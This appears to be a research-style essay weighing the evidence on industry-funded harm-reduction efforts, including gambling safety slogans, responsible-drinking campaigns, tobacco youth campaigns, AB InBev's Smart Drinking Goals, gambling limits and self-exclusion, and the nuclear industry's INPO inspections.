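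Public criticism led to one clear correction in Australia. The industry had sent misleading posters about alcohol and pregnancy to hospitals and doctors' clinics across the country, and they were taken down after bad press.

### "When the fun stops, stop"

Accuracy is less of a problem with gambling slogans, because they contain so little information. The best-studied one came from the Senet Group. Four of Britain's largest gambling companies (William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power) set up the group in 2014 in response to public concern about gambling advertising. Its board had two industry members, two lay members and an independent chair. In 2015 the group launched the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", created by a London advertising agency that also worked for gambling companies.

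*When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group's chief executive told a local radio station that its research among gamblers had found that an early sign of addiction was that people stopped enjoying themselves. The slogan could have been useful if it had taught gamblers to notice this, but the posters printed FUN in bigger letters than the rest. The group adjusted the sizes in June 2015, but FUN was still bigger than STOP. One animated advertisement warned against chasing losses by showing a fluffy white puppy chasing its tail.

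The Senet Group was also unclear about whom it was addressing. It told the government that a light tone was wrong for messages aimed specifically at problem gamblers, but on its website it defended the light tone as the way to reach young men, whom it described as more likely to be problem gamblers.

By 2018 the slogan appeared on about 40% of British gambling advertisements. The group paid a market research company to survey around 2,000 adults online twice a year from 2015 to 2017, asking whether they recognized the campaign and whether it had made them gamble more responsibly. Based on their answers, the group claimed that the campaign had helped more than a third of regular gamblers to control their gambling. But the surveys had no control group and used no betting records, so respondents who said the campaign had made them more careful may have been right or may have just given the answer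 that sounded best.

In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which rules on complaints about British advertising, rejected the Senet Group's claim that the campaign reduced harm. The head of the Gambling Commission said he gave little weight to claims about the campaign from "the same marketing team that invented it". The Senet Group continued to claim success until it dissolved in April 2020, when the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body, took over the slogan.

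#### Three betting experiments

A better test is to let people bet real money, show the slogan to some of them at random and see who bets more. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, described three preregistered experiments of this kind, which they published in full in 2022. (Preregistered means that the researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the data.)

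In the first, 500 people could place up to nine bets of 10p each on the final of the FA Cup, a football tournament, at a bookmaker's odds, or keep the money. Those who saw the slogan made 41.3% of the available bets, compared with 37.8% for those who did not. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.61, so the slogan's effect on the odds of placing a bet could have been anything from a 7% decrease to a 61% increase. This makes a large benefit very unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the slogan encouraged betting.

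The industry objected that the message lacked the GambleAware and over-18 logos that normally went with it, that the stakes were too small, and that people weren't betting their own money. For the next two experiments, Newall and colleagues copied the current message from the industry's website and gave each person a £3 bonus for completing an earlier task. People could keep the bonus or bet as much of it as they liked. One experiment offered online roulette to 1,500 people, who saw the message in yellow, in black and white, or not at all. The other offered football bets to 1,000 people, with or without the yellow message.

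No version reduced betting in either experiment. The only clear difference was in the roulette game, where people who saw the yellow slogan bet a larger share of their money. Each experiment made several comparisons, so one such result could easily be luck, and it is safer to conclude that the slogans had no effect than that they backfired.

The £3 bonus only partly answers the industry's last objection, because people are freer with money that a researcher has just given them. A bigger worry is that British gamblers had by then been seeing the slogan for about five years, so one more showing might change nothing even if the campaign had once taught people something. The industry could fairly defend the slogan on those grounds, but it never collected the evidence to support that defence. Commenting on these experiments, Rintoul (2022) noted in *Can slogans prevent gambling harm?* that good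 evaluations of ways to reduce gambling harm are rare. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* (Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues, 2024) found 166 relevant articles published since 2017, of which eight were randomized trials.

### The replacement slogan, and better ones

In October 2021 most of the British industry switched to the slogan "Take time to think", in the same colours. Many of the same researchers tested it within seven months. For *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues paid 2,278 online gamblers £5 to type out distorted letters, a dull task meant to make the money feel like their own. The gamblers could then bet it on roulette. One group saw no message, a second saw the slogan on the screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up of the slogan before playing.

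Both message groups bet a smaller share of their money than the control group, by about 2 percentage points. This is more encouraging than the old slogan's results, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The slogan did not clearly make people take time to think. Players who had closed the pop-up waited about half a second longer between spins than the control group, a difference well within the range of chance. Fewer than 3% of people in each group asked to open the website of GamCare, the treatment charity.

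Although the game is artificial, this method can detect an effect when the change to the game is big enough. In an earlier roulette experiment with about 1,000 people, members of the same team made players wait at least 60 seconds between spins, which cut the share of money they bet by 4.6 percentage points.

More carefully written messages may do a little better. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) tested two on British gamblers. The researchers worked at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and the industry again provided the money, but through settlements that companies agree with the regulator, the Gambling Commission. The 4,532 participants saw a mock gambling site with no message, an informative message adapted from a real operator's, or one of the two new messages, which compared gambling to a rollercoaster and presented safety tools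 as something for everybody.

The new messages raised the average stated likelihood of taking protective steps, such as setting a spending limit, from 21.1% to as much as 24.5%. The gain came from people with no sign of a gambling problem, and the messages did not clearly change the intentions of people who already showed some sign of one. They also did not clearly work better than the operator's own message.

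On the mock site, about 8% of the control group left without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw a message. Those who stayed bet about as much as before. But the money was imaginary, and these people had come to fill in a survey rather than to gamble, so they lost nothing by leaving. The site also had none of the promotions that compete for attention on a real one, yet only 42% to 55% of those shown a message remembered seeing it a few minutes later.

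Records from real gambling also suggest small effects. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used data on 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 slot players. Among highly involved gamblers, 0.67% stopped at once when a simple pop-up appeared, and 1.39% did so when a fuller one also compared them with other players and corrected common mistakes about luck. That is about twice as many, but only seven more people in every thousand, and players were not randomly assigned to the two versions.

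Any slogan also has to compete with the industry's other advertising. Researchers at the University of Bristol compared the £3.3 million spent in 2019 on GambleAware's Bet Regret campaign with the more than £1.5 billion a year that gambling companies spend on advertising. Even a brilliant campaign might have struggled when the companies were spending roughly £450 for every £1 spent on it.

Companies can also choose a slogan that is unlikely to put anybody off. In Australia, gambling advertisements now carry messages that independent researchers designed, including "Chances are you're about to lose", which a bookmaker would be unlikely to choose.

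### Posters in a pretend bar

Moss and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of responsible drinking messages on attentional allocation and drinking behaviour*, built a mock bar in a university laboratory and ran four experiments, each with 35 to 80 students. The students believed they were rating the taste of drinks, but the researchers were measuring how much they drank. Students drank more when responsible-drinking posters hung on the walls, and an eye-tracking experiment found that they barely looked at the posters.

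One explanation is that a poster about alcohol reminds people of alcohol. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2023) suggests another, that people begin to resist an instruction they have seen too many times. The first seems more likely if students hardly looked at the posters, but both are guesses.

A larger trial did not find the same thing. In *Impact of alcohol-promoting and alcohol-warning advertisements on alcohol consumption*, Stautz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 204 heavy drinkers aged 18 to 25 to watch ten video advertisements that either promoted alcohol, warned about it or were unrelated to it. The participants then took the same kind of taste test. The type of advertisement had no overall effect on how much they drank. Moss worked on this trial too, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the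 difference. It may be because this trial used videos instead of posters and tested heavy drinkers instead of ordinary students.

Jones and colleagues (2016) pooled a dozen of their own laboratory's taste-test studies and found that people who normally drank more also drank more in the test, so the tests do measure something real. But the drinks are free, the session is short, and participants aren't out with friends or planning how to get home. A taste test can detect a momentary urge to drink but not whether someone cuts down over the next year, so it is a fairer test of a poster on a pub wall than of a website or a long television campaign.

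There is also reason to doubt the null result in the trial by Stautz and colleagues, because the advertisements for alcohol made no difference to drinking either. Brewers presumably wouldn't spend heavily on advertising that had no effect, so the trial may have missed effects that build up slowly, including those of warnings. Moss's results are better treated as a reason to test posters before printing them than as proof that the posters do harm.

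None of this isolates the effect of having the industry write the message. An Australian study, described by van Schalkwyk and colleagues, comes closer by comparing advertisements about reducing alcohol harm from public health agencies with those from industry-funded bodies. The industry-funded advertisements did less to make people want to cut down and left them with a more positive impression of drinkers. But this study too measured what people intended and felt, not how much they drank. The best comparison of effects on smoking itself comes from American television.

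### Two campaigns paid for with tobacco money

In 1998 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, launched "Think. Don't Smoke", a television campaign for teenagers. Its advertisements showed young people deciding that they didn't need cigarettes to fit in, but contained little about disease or tobacco companies' conduct.

Tobacco companies also paid for the rival campaign, "truth", but did not run it. Their 1998 settlement with the American states required them to fund a new charity, the American Legacy Foundation, whose board consisted of state officials and public health experts. "Truth" went on air in 2000 and attacked the companies directly. In its best-known advertisement, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from smoking.

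*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly et al., 2002) compared the two campaigns using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and another ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes than those who had not, after adjusting for other differences between them. Those who had seen "Think. Don't Smoke" generally did not hold stronger anti-tobacco attitudes than those who had not, and they were more open to smoking.

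These surveys measured attitudes, but *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (2005) examined smoking itself. Farrelly and colleagues used annual national surveys of about 50,000 school students from 1997 to 2002 and compared television markets where "truth" ran more often with those where it ran less. Between 1999 and 2002 the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%. They attributed about 22% of this fall, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, to the campaign, which amounted to some 300,000 fewer young smokers. A third study (2009) followed nearly 9,000 young people for several years and linked exposure to "truth" with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke.

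The evidence is observational, and smoking was also falling for other reasons, including a sharp rise in cigarette prices after the settlement and several states' own campaigns. The researchers adjusted for such factors, but places that saw more of the advertisements may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The finding against Philip Morris is weaker, because teenagers already curious about smoking may have been more likely to remember its advertisements. The American Legacy Foundation also paid for the work, and its president co-authored the first two studies. The Senet Group's surveys had the same kind of conflict of interest, but these studies used far better methods.

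Other researchers have partly confirmed the result. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) matched the television ratings of tobacco companies' prevention advertisements to surveys of more than 100,000 students. Advertisements aimed at young people were largely unrelated to smoking. Those that urged parents to talk to their children were associated with stronger intentions to smoke among older students. So "Think. Don't Smoke" probably did little, and the evidence that it made teenagers more inclined to smoke is weak.

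The two campaigns differed in style, content and timing as well as in who controlled them, so no one can measure the effect of control alone. But control very likely explains much of the difference in content. Philip Morris seems unlikely to have paid for body bags outside a cigarette company's door unless a legal settlement obliged it to.

Even then, the companies kept some influence through the terms of the settlement, which barred the foundation's campaigns from vilifying them. Lorillard, another cigarette maker, claimed that the "truth" campaign broke this rule, and the foundation fought the case until it won in Delaware's supreme court in 2006. By then it had much less to spend, because the settlement guaranteed the main payments for public education only until 2003, and the companies stopped making them after that.

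## What the programmes and tools have done to harm

Researchers have tested few industry-funded programmes as carefully as "truth". For most of the alcohol industry's programmes, nobody has done a study that could show whether harm fell. The evidence on gambling tools such as spending limits and self-exclusion is better, but few gamblers use them.

### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

Mialon and McCambridge searched seven databases in July 2017 for studies of initiatives on harmful drinking by alcohol companies and their social aspects organizations. They found 21 studies, which contained no robust evidence that the initiatives reduce harmful drinking. Few tried to measure an effect on drinking. Many analysed press releases, websites or company reports, and about half described their methods too briefly for anyone to judge how biased they were.

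A lack of good evidence is different from evidence that a programme fails. Suppose a town has about 100 drink-driving crashes a year and a campaign prevents 5% of them. Chance alone typically makes two such years differ by about 14 crashes, so comparing the year before the campaign with the year after could not reveal the five it prevented. In a country with 10,000 crashes a year, the same campaign would prevent 500, and the typical difference due to chance would be only about 140. A study that finds no effect is evidence against a programme only if the study was large enough to detect a worthwhile effect.

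Mialon and McCambridge blur this distinction when they conclude that the initiatives studied so far "do not contribute" to reducing harmful drinking. They also left out local projects, training for bar staff and reductions in drink strength, because they wanted to examine national or international work with no other business purpose. That scope is reasonable, but companies have the most direct control over what staff serve and how strong a drink is, so the review doesn't test the best case for involving them.

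Drink-driving should be another favourable case, since preventing it costs a brewer very little. Mialon and McCambridge describe an audit by Esser and colleagues (2016) of 266 of the industry's drink-driving activities. The industry reported evaluating more than a third of them (at least 89). Only 3% of those evaluations, or about three, measured outcomes that could show an effect on drink-driving, and none was rigorous. Fewer than 1% of the activities used an approach supported by scientific evidence. Judging from the activities' content, the auditors thought 88% could serve as marketing and more than two-thirds could do harm, but they did not measure harm.

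The industry has long known about this gap. In 1984 Marcus Grant surveyed the education programmes that drinks trade associations sponsored and pointed out that they lacked independent evaluation. Grant later became the founding president of the International Center for Alcohol Policies, the producers' own body. The absence of good results after so many years is some evidence against the programmes, since a company with a convincing result would have strong reason to publish it, but the evidence is weak because so few companies measured anything.

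A newer study, *Drink, but don't drive?* (2020), does not fill the gap because it is mainly about the industry's influence on policy. Hoe, Taber and colleagues interviewed 20 experts and analysed 94 documents about the industry's role in road safety worldwide. They suggest that the industry's opposition may help to explain why few countries' drink-driving laws meet international best practice.

### AB InBev's billion dollars

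AB InBev, the world's largest brewer, promised much better evidence in 2015, when it launched its Global Smart Drinking Goals with numerical targets, deadlines and a $1 billion budget. Sustainable Brands, a trade outlet, reported then that outside experts would oversee the evaluation and publish the results. This table shows the results and spending from *The Global Smart Drinking Goals*, a Georgetown University case study (Manteghi and Sidibé, 2025).

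| Goal | Reported result | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cut harmful drinking by at least 10% in six cities by the end of 2020 | Met in one city | More than $250 million |
| Spend at least $1 billion on social marketing and related programmes by the end of 2025 | $1.065 billion across all four goals by 2024 | More than $250 million on social marketing |
| Put guidance labels on all beer in all markets by the end of 2021 | Met, including in 26 countries that did not require labels | More than $500 million |
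| Make no- and lower-alcohol beer at least 20% of volume by the end of 2025 | 6% to 7% | $51 million |

The spending is about $107 million a year, or less than 0.2% of the company's 2024 revenue of $60 billion. Manteghi and Sidibé describe the labelling effort, about half of the total, as "valued at" more than $500 million. The $1 billion total may therefore include the value the company assigned to space on its own bottles, as well as cash.

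#### The evaluation it planned

In 2017 the company created the AB InBev Foundation, promised it $150 million over ten years and gave it most of the responsibility for the city projects. The cities were Zacatecas in Mexico, Brasilia in Brazil, Columbus in the United States, Leuven in Belgium, Jiangshan in China and Johannesburg in South Africa. According to the company's account in *Global Smart Drinking Goals*, from the trade body FoodDrinkEurope, experts helped it find the cities where it could have the most impact. *COVID-19 and International Efforts to Reduce Harmful Drinking* (Simons-Rudolph, Lilliott-González and colleagues, 2022) calls the selection "largely opportunistic". The company needed a local brewer or distributor and a government willing to sign an agreement.

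The Foundation hired HBSA, a research group attached to the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation in the United States, to measure the results. *Design and outcome measures for the AB InBev Global Smart Drinking Goals* (Miller, Ringwalt and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan. HBSA matched each city with a similar one that would not have the programme, such as Aguascalientes for Zacatecas. Yearly surveys, initially of about 1,500 adults in each city, would track alcohol consumption per person and the total harm from drinking, measured in years of healthy life lost. In the United States, a death in a crash counted as about 48 years and a physical assault as 0.11.

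The comparison cities were essential because harm was already falling, so a city might have met a 10% target by doing nothing. Worldwide, deaths from alcohol per 100,000 people fell by more than 20% between 2010 and 2019, according to World Health Organization figures that Manteghi and Sidibé quote.

Miller and colleagues also negotiated a four-year contract, so they did not need to please the Foundation every year to keep the work. They could publish without interference, although the Foundation could comment on a late draft. They registered the study in advance, arranged to share their data, and barred the company from mentioning them in publicity that advanced its business. These terms protected the evaluators' freedom to report their findings but did not oblige anyone to pay for surveys after the contract ended.

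The target was very ambitious for the methods on offer, as two examples from Miller and colleagues show. In screening and brief intervention, health workers ask patients about their drinking and briefly counsel those who drink too much. If this reached 10% of drinkers, 80% of those who needed advice received it, and the advice cut their drinking by 12%, harmful drinking in the city would fall by 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.96%. If random breath tests cut drink-driving crashes by 15%, total harm from alcohol in Zacatecas would fall by 0.15 × 0.089, or about 1.3%, because drink-driving accounted for 8.9% of that harm.

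Together these two programmes would achieve less than a quarter of the target. The Foundation wanted each programme it funded to contribute at least two percentage points, and neither of these would. The surveys were also too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 9%. A 4% cut in a city's harm would have been a real achievement, but the evaluation would probably have missed it.

The local committees made the task harder at first by choosing programmes with little evidence behind them. Zacatecas's first programmes included school plays and pamphlets, and a safe-ride scheme in one of the cities made matters worse. The Foundation then took control of most of the funding and pushed the committees towards better-tested methods. Some committee members resented this, but it was a sensible use of a funder's power.

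#### What happened in the cities

Manteghi and Sidibé count Zacatecas as the only success, for "contributing to a 10% reduction in harmful drinking" by 2020. They report that Brasilia came close and that two other cities made partial progress. The project in Jiangshan never officially launched. For Zacatecas, they don't give the size of the fall, the years they compared, the trend in Aguascalientes or a reference. "Contributing" could also mean that the programme caused only a small part of the fall.

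The pandemic makes the claim harder to interpret. Simons-Rudolph and colleagues found that the cities had planned 37 programmes for 2020, of which 10 continued, 14 paused and 13 stopped pending a review. In late March 2020, Mexico suspended alcohol production, and state and local governments restricted sales. If the Zacatecas figure includes 2020, those restrictions could explain much of the fall.

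If the figure covers only earlier years, a law may deserve much of the credit. In 2018 Zacatecas required bars and shops to stop selling alcohol earlier. AB InBev's local affiliate helped pass the law and replaced the operators of its own shops who repeatedly sold to minors. A company driven only by sales would be unlikely to back earlier closing, so this is some of the best evidence in the programme's favour. But it supports regulation at least as much as it supports voluntary programmes.

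The surveys in the pilot cities stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Manteghi and Sidibé explain that the surveys had become more costly and difficult to carry out. The pandemic justified pausing them in 2020, but cost is a poor reason for a billion-dollar programme with five years left not to restart them. In September 2025, the study's registry entry, *Evaluation of Global Smart Drinking Goals Initiative*, still listed it as recruiting participants, though researchers often neglect to update such entries.

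The Foundation did pay for plenty of research, and AB InBev's *Evidence Based Solutions* counts more than 25 peer-reviewed articles. They include useful work on particular methods, but the published papers on the cities mostly address narrower questions than the one the evaluation was set up to answer. Simons-Rudolph and colleagues, who included a Foundation employee, interviewed staff and committee members about the pandemic. *Effects of A Family-Based Program for Reducing Risk for Youth Alcohol Use* (Montero-Zamora, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested a course for parents in Zacatecas on a sample of 268, and examined family risk factors for young people's drinking rather than harm across a city.

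AB InBev mostly reports its activity. Its *Multi-Year Pilots* describes progress on the city goal as 72 interventions in 24 countries, and Manteghi and Sidibé count 186 initiatives in 35 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. The Foundation estimates that its digital screening apps have reached about 20 million people, but it bases that figure on the populations of the places where the apps are available, and most of those people may never have opened one.

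In the Arusha region of Tanzania, local authorities used a data app supported by the Foundation to find where motorcycle crashes were common, then added signs and buffer zones. Manteghi and Sidibé report that crashes had fallen by 30% by 2023. Such measures could plausibly save lives without persuading anyone to drink less. But places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway, and without a comparison area no one can tell how much of the fall the measures caused.

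#### Weaker beer and labels

The target for no- and lower-alcohol beer could have reduced harm without much effort from drinkers. Suppose the company sells 100 litres of beer, of which 7 are alcohol-free and the rest are 5% alcohol. If the alcohol-free share rises to 20 litres and total sales stay the same, the alcohol sold falls from 4.65 litres to 4.0, or by 14%. But the company also counted beer of up to 3.5% towards the target. If both the original 7 litres and the added 13 are that strong, the alcohol sold falls by only about 4%.

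Both calculations assume that people drink the weaker beer instead of ordinary beer, but Manteghi and Sidibé cite World Health Organization studies in which heavy drinkers often drank both. The weaker beer's share of sales also stayed between 6% and 7% for ten years. Low demand seems a likelier explanation for this than bad faith, because the company could make money from these products, although it spent only a tenth as much on them as on labels.

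The labels advise drinkers to eat, alternate beer with water and plan a safe ride home. The company met its labelling goal at considerable expense, but an adviser told Manteghi and Sidibé that "no one knows if they were effective". Manteghi and Sidibé argue that if health authorities endorse voluntary labels, "the need for government mandates for labeling can be reduced", which they consider an advantage. It could be a disadvantage for public health, because a company can withdraw a voluntary label and a government might have required a stronger warning.

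#### Who paid for the case study

Georgetown University's *How AB InBev Turned its 10-Year, $1B Corporate Social Responsibility Initiative* discloses that AB InBev and its Foundation paid for the 2025 case study. Sidibé sits on the Foundation's board. AB InBev had also paid the two organizations that produced the study to help carry out the programme, so they were partly judging their own work. They had disclosed similar funding in Business for Impact's *AB InBev and Smart Drinking* (2021), which covered the first five years.

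The head of the Georgetown centre called the programme a "landmark achievement", and AB InBev's *10 Years of Consistency* advertises the study as demonstrating "the power of moderation". Yet Manteghi and Sidibé openly report the missed targets and missing data. Those admissions are fairly believable because they embarrass the funder, but the reported success in Zacatecas needs independent evidence.

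### England's Responsibility Deal

The Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the British government launched in 2011, tested voluntary action on a national scale. Companies chose from a list of pledges on alcohol, food, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, who expected partnership to bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

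The first alcohol pledges were mostly about information. Companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on shelves would show their alcohol units, the official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, six health organizations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, helped with the early discussions but refused to sign. They objected to the industry's conflict of interest, thought the measures were weak, and found it unclear what would happen to companies that broke their promises.

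In 2012 the companies also promised to take a billion units of alcohol a year out of the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. That was about 2% of all the alcohol sold in Britain. AB InBev, for example, reduced Stella Artois from 5% to 4.8%, which cut the alcohol in each pint by 4%. Weaker drinks can help people who never read a leaflet, so this pledge was probably the best of the alcohol pledges.

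The Department of Health announced in 2014 that the companies had passed the target. John Holmes and colleagues at the University of Sheffield replied in the *BMJ* in 2015 that the official analysis could not support this claim. One difficulty is that the average strength of drinks can fall for other reasons. In October 2011 the government had cut the tax on weak beer and raised it on very strong beer, which gave brewers a reason to change their recipes whether or not they had signed the pledge. The alcohol in British drinks may have fallen by a billion units, but nobody has shown that the pledge caused it.

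Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal more broadly. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) tested its exercise pledges in two ways. They reviewed the evidence on whether the promised actions would work, and they examined companies' plans and progress reports to judge whether the pledges had led to anything new. The second test is an easy way to start estimating what would have happened without the Deal, because a pledge can't have caused something the company was already doing. The team also applied it to the alcohol pledges and concluded that most signatories had probably promised what they were already doing.

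Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, later tried to explain the Deal's "lack of impact". The journal editorial *Alcohol Policy and Public Health* summarizes their main finding, that the companies largely decided which pledges existed and who adopted them. Unsurprisingly, the companies preferred pledges that would change little. The researchers inferred much of this from documents, and progress reports may omit some useful work. But if the Deal had changed behaviour on a large scale, the companies should have been able to show it.

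### Spending limits and pop-ups in gambling

Gambling companies could produce much better evidence than brewers, because an online account records every bet. Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of harm-minimization tools published between 2015 and July 2022. The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation paid for the review.

Capping their own spending seems to help some customers, but very few do it. In the analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, only 1.31% had set a limit. Riley and colleagues also describe an Australian study in which Heirene and Gainsbury messaged users of online betting sites to encourage them to set a deposit limit. Among about 25,000 customers, 0.71% of those who received a message set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who did not. That is a ninefold increase, but only about six more people in every thousand.

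Low uptake restricts what a voluntary tool can achieve. If 1.31% of customers set a limit and each halves their losses as a result, customers' total losses fall by about 0.66%, assuming those who set limits are average spenders. A compulsory limit for everybody would only need to reduce losses by 0.66% on average to match that reduction. It could reduce losses much more if it were low enough to stop the heaviest losses.

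People who set limits also break them. Rodda and colleagues offered gamblers in venues a short session to help them stick to a spending limit. Those who received it intended to spend less over the next month, but they exceeded their limits, as did the control group. Someone who reaches a limit on one website can usually open another. A limit applied by the bank or payment service would prevent this, and gamblers in a small interview study liked the idea.

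Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, requires every customer to have a loss limit, so uptake is not its main problem. Clune and colleagues describe a study of a message sent to customers who had used up 80% of their limit. Customers who received it then gambled less than matched customers who had not, but the highest spenders showed no clear change. This is a serious weakness because the highest spenders are the most likely to lose more than they can afford. A binding limit might still protect them.

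Pop-up messages also reach people who never sign up for anything. Clune and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 30 earlier reviews, in which Blank and colleagues judged pop-ups the most promising way to help people restrict their own gambling, particularly when the messages are alarming and backed by doctors or government. The effects in real use are still modest, as the large slot-machine study showed. In one study, pop-ups helped players keep to their limits, except for those who gambled mainly to make money.

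Blank and colleagues also found little evidence to support the industry's efforts to restrict the supply of gambling. That may be because companies rarely try anything that would reduce gambling much. In the earlier roulette experiment, a compulsory one-minute wait between spins cut betting more clearly than any slogan did. A casino that introduced such a delay on its own could expect to lose customers to its competitors.

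### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion lets gamblers ban themselves from a venue or website for a set period. The evidence for it is stronger than for most voluntary tools, at least for people who already want to stop. Riley and colleagues describe a study by Hing and colleagues in which people who excluded themselves did about as well in the short term as people who had counselling, and stopped gambling sooner. In another study, problem gambling symptoms had fallen after six months, but they had fallen less among the fifth of participants who had tried to break their ban.

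Most of this research has no randomly assigned control group, and people tend to ban themselves when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. Riley and colleagues describe one randomized trial of a ban, which covered online gambling and lasted only seven days. The ban reduced cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling but did not change how much people gambled soon afterwards.

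Longer bans look more useful. Luquiens and colleagues followed online poker players for a year after their self-imposed bans expired and compared them with similar players who had not excluded themselves. The players who had banned themselves spent less time and money on the game. But heavier gamblers who had chosen bans of less than three months spent as much as their counterparts. In a separate seven-year study, more than two-thirds of players returned to gambling after their first ban.

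Bans also fail because venues don't enforce them. In a study of a scheme covering many venues, about a third of participants gambled at a place they had banned themselves from. Hayer and colleagues found that poor checks let excluded players back in, and that staff responded properly to signs of problem gambling in only 7% of cases. They blamed the conflict between protecting gamblers and making money from them. Staff may also lack confidence. Clune and colleagues describe interviews with 20 employees of a Sydney club, whose floor staff worried about misjudging a customer and felt their training had not prepared them to intervene.

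Since 2020 British online gambling operators have had to join GAMSTOP, a national scheme that lets people block themselves from all licensed gambling websites with one registration. Swiss law requires casinos to ban customers who they believe are gambling beyond their means, and a ban at one casino applies at all of them. A study that followed casino customers for eight years found that voluntary and imposed bans were associated with similar falls in gambling. But another study found that many banned gamblers carried on in neighbouring jurisdictions, and British gamblers can similarly turn to unlicensed websites.

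### Treatment

Treatment is probably the most useful thing gambling companies' donations have bought. Trials in several countries have found that cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and habits behind their gambling, reduces gambling problems at least in the months after treatment. GambleAware paid for clinics that used this and similar methods, so the clinics very likely helped many patients.

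Nobody knows how much the clinics helped, because British researchers had not run a randomized trial in more than twenty years of voluntary funding. Clinics can compare patients' scores before and after therapy, but this overstates the benefit if people seek help during a crisis that would have eased anyway. It also misses those who drop out. A trial that randomly offered some patients a different therapy, or a slightly later start where that was safe, would give a much better answer.

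Treatment reaches too few people to reduce harm much across a country, however effective it is. Riley and colleagues cite research in which only one in five people with gambling problems, and one in 25 at moderate risk, had sought help. About 1.3 million British adults scored in the problem gambling range in 2025. If all 11,960 people GambleAware's services treated in the year to March 2025 had been in that range and recovered completely, the total would have fallen by less than 1%.

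## Industry-paid bodies with a better record, and what set them apart

Some industry-paid bodies have done much better than this. American power companies pay for inspectors who have helped get executives fired, and carmakers have helped pay for research that supported costly limits on pollution. Insurers, internet companies and clothing brands fund three more bodies with good results. In each case it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the body caused. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shared many features with these bodies, yet its members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

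### Inspections in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect the plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Companies pay according to how many reactors they own, and INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 per reactor.

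On paper, INPO looks less independent than Drinkaware because its board consists mainly of chief executives from the industry. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says these chief executives "expect us to be demanding of their performance". An INPO executive has an interest in saying this, but the inspections support it.

According to the oil spill commission, INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each plant every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read out the grades to all the chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant had received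 a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns jointly, charges the plants with the best grades lower premiums. It expects its customers to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. By 2011 no company had tried the alternative, so companies have little practical choice about joining, although the law doesn't require it. The companies also share the cost of each other's disasters. If the claims from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, American law makes all reactor owners contribute to a second layer of cover, which Oil and Gas Investor, a trade magazine, puts at more than $10 billion.

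INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly, INPO sent more inspectors and more letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism mattered partly because the NRC could close the plant.

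#### What happened to safety

The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the typical reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000. These shutdowns matter because each one tests the safety systems. Workers' collective radiation dose in 2018 was about a seventh of its level in the 1980s. The Nuclear Energy Institute is the industry's lobby, but these figures measure what happened in the plants rather than how many inspections were done.

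It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every company joined and researchers have no non-members to compare. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself credits the companies, the NRC and better ways of calculating risk as well as INPO. The news report Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in INPO's favour. That research is a master's thesis, Khan (1998), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Because it simulated INPO's effect on a computer, it can show only how INPO might help.

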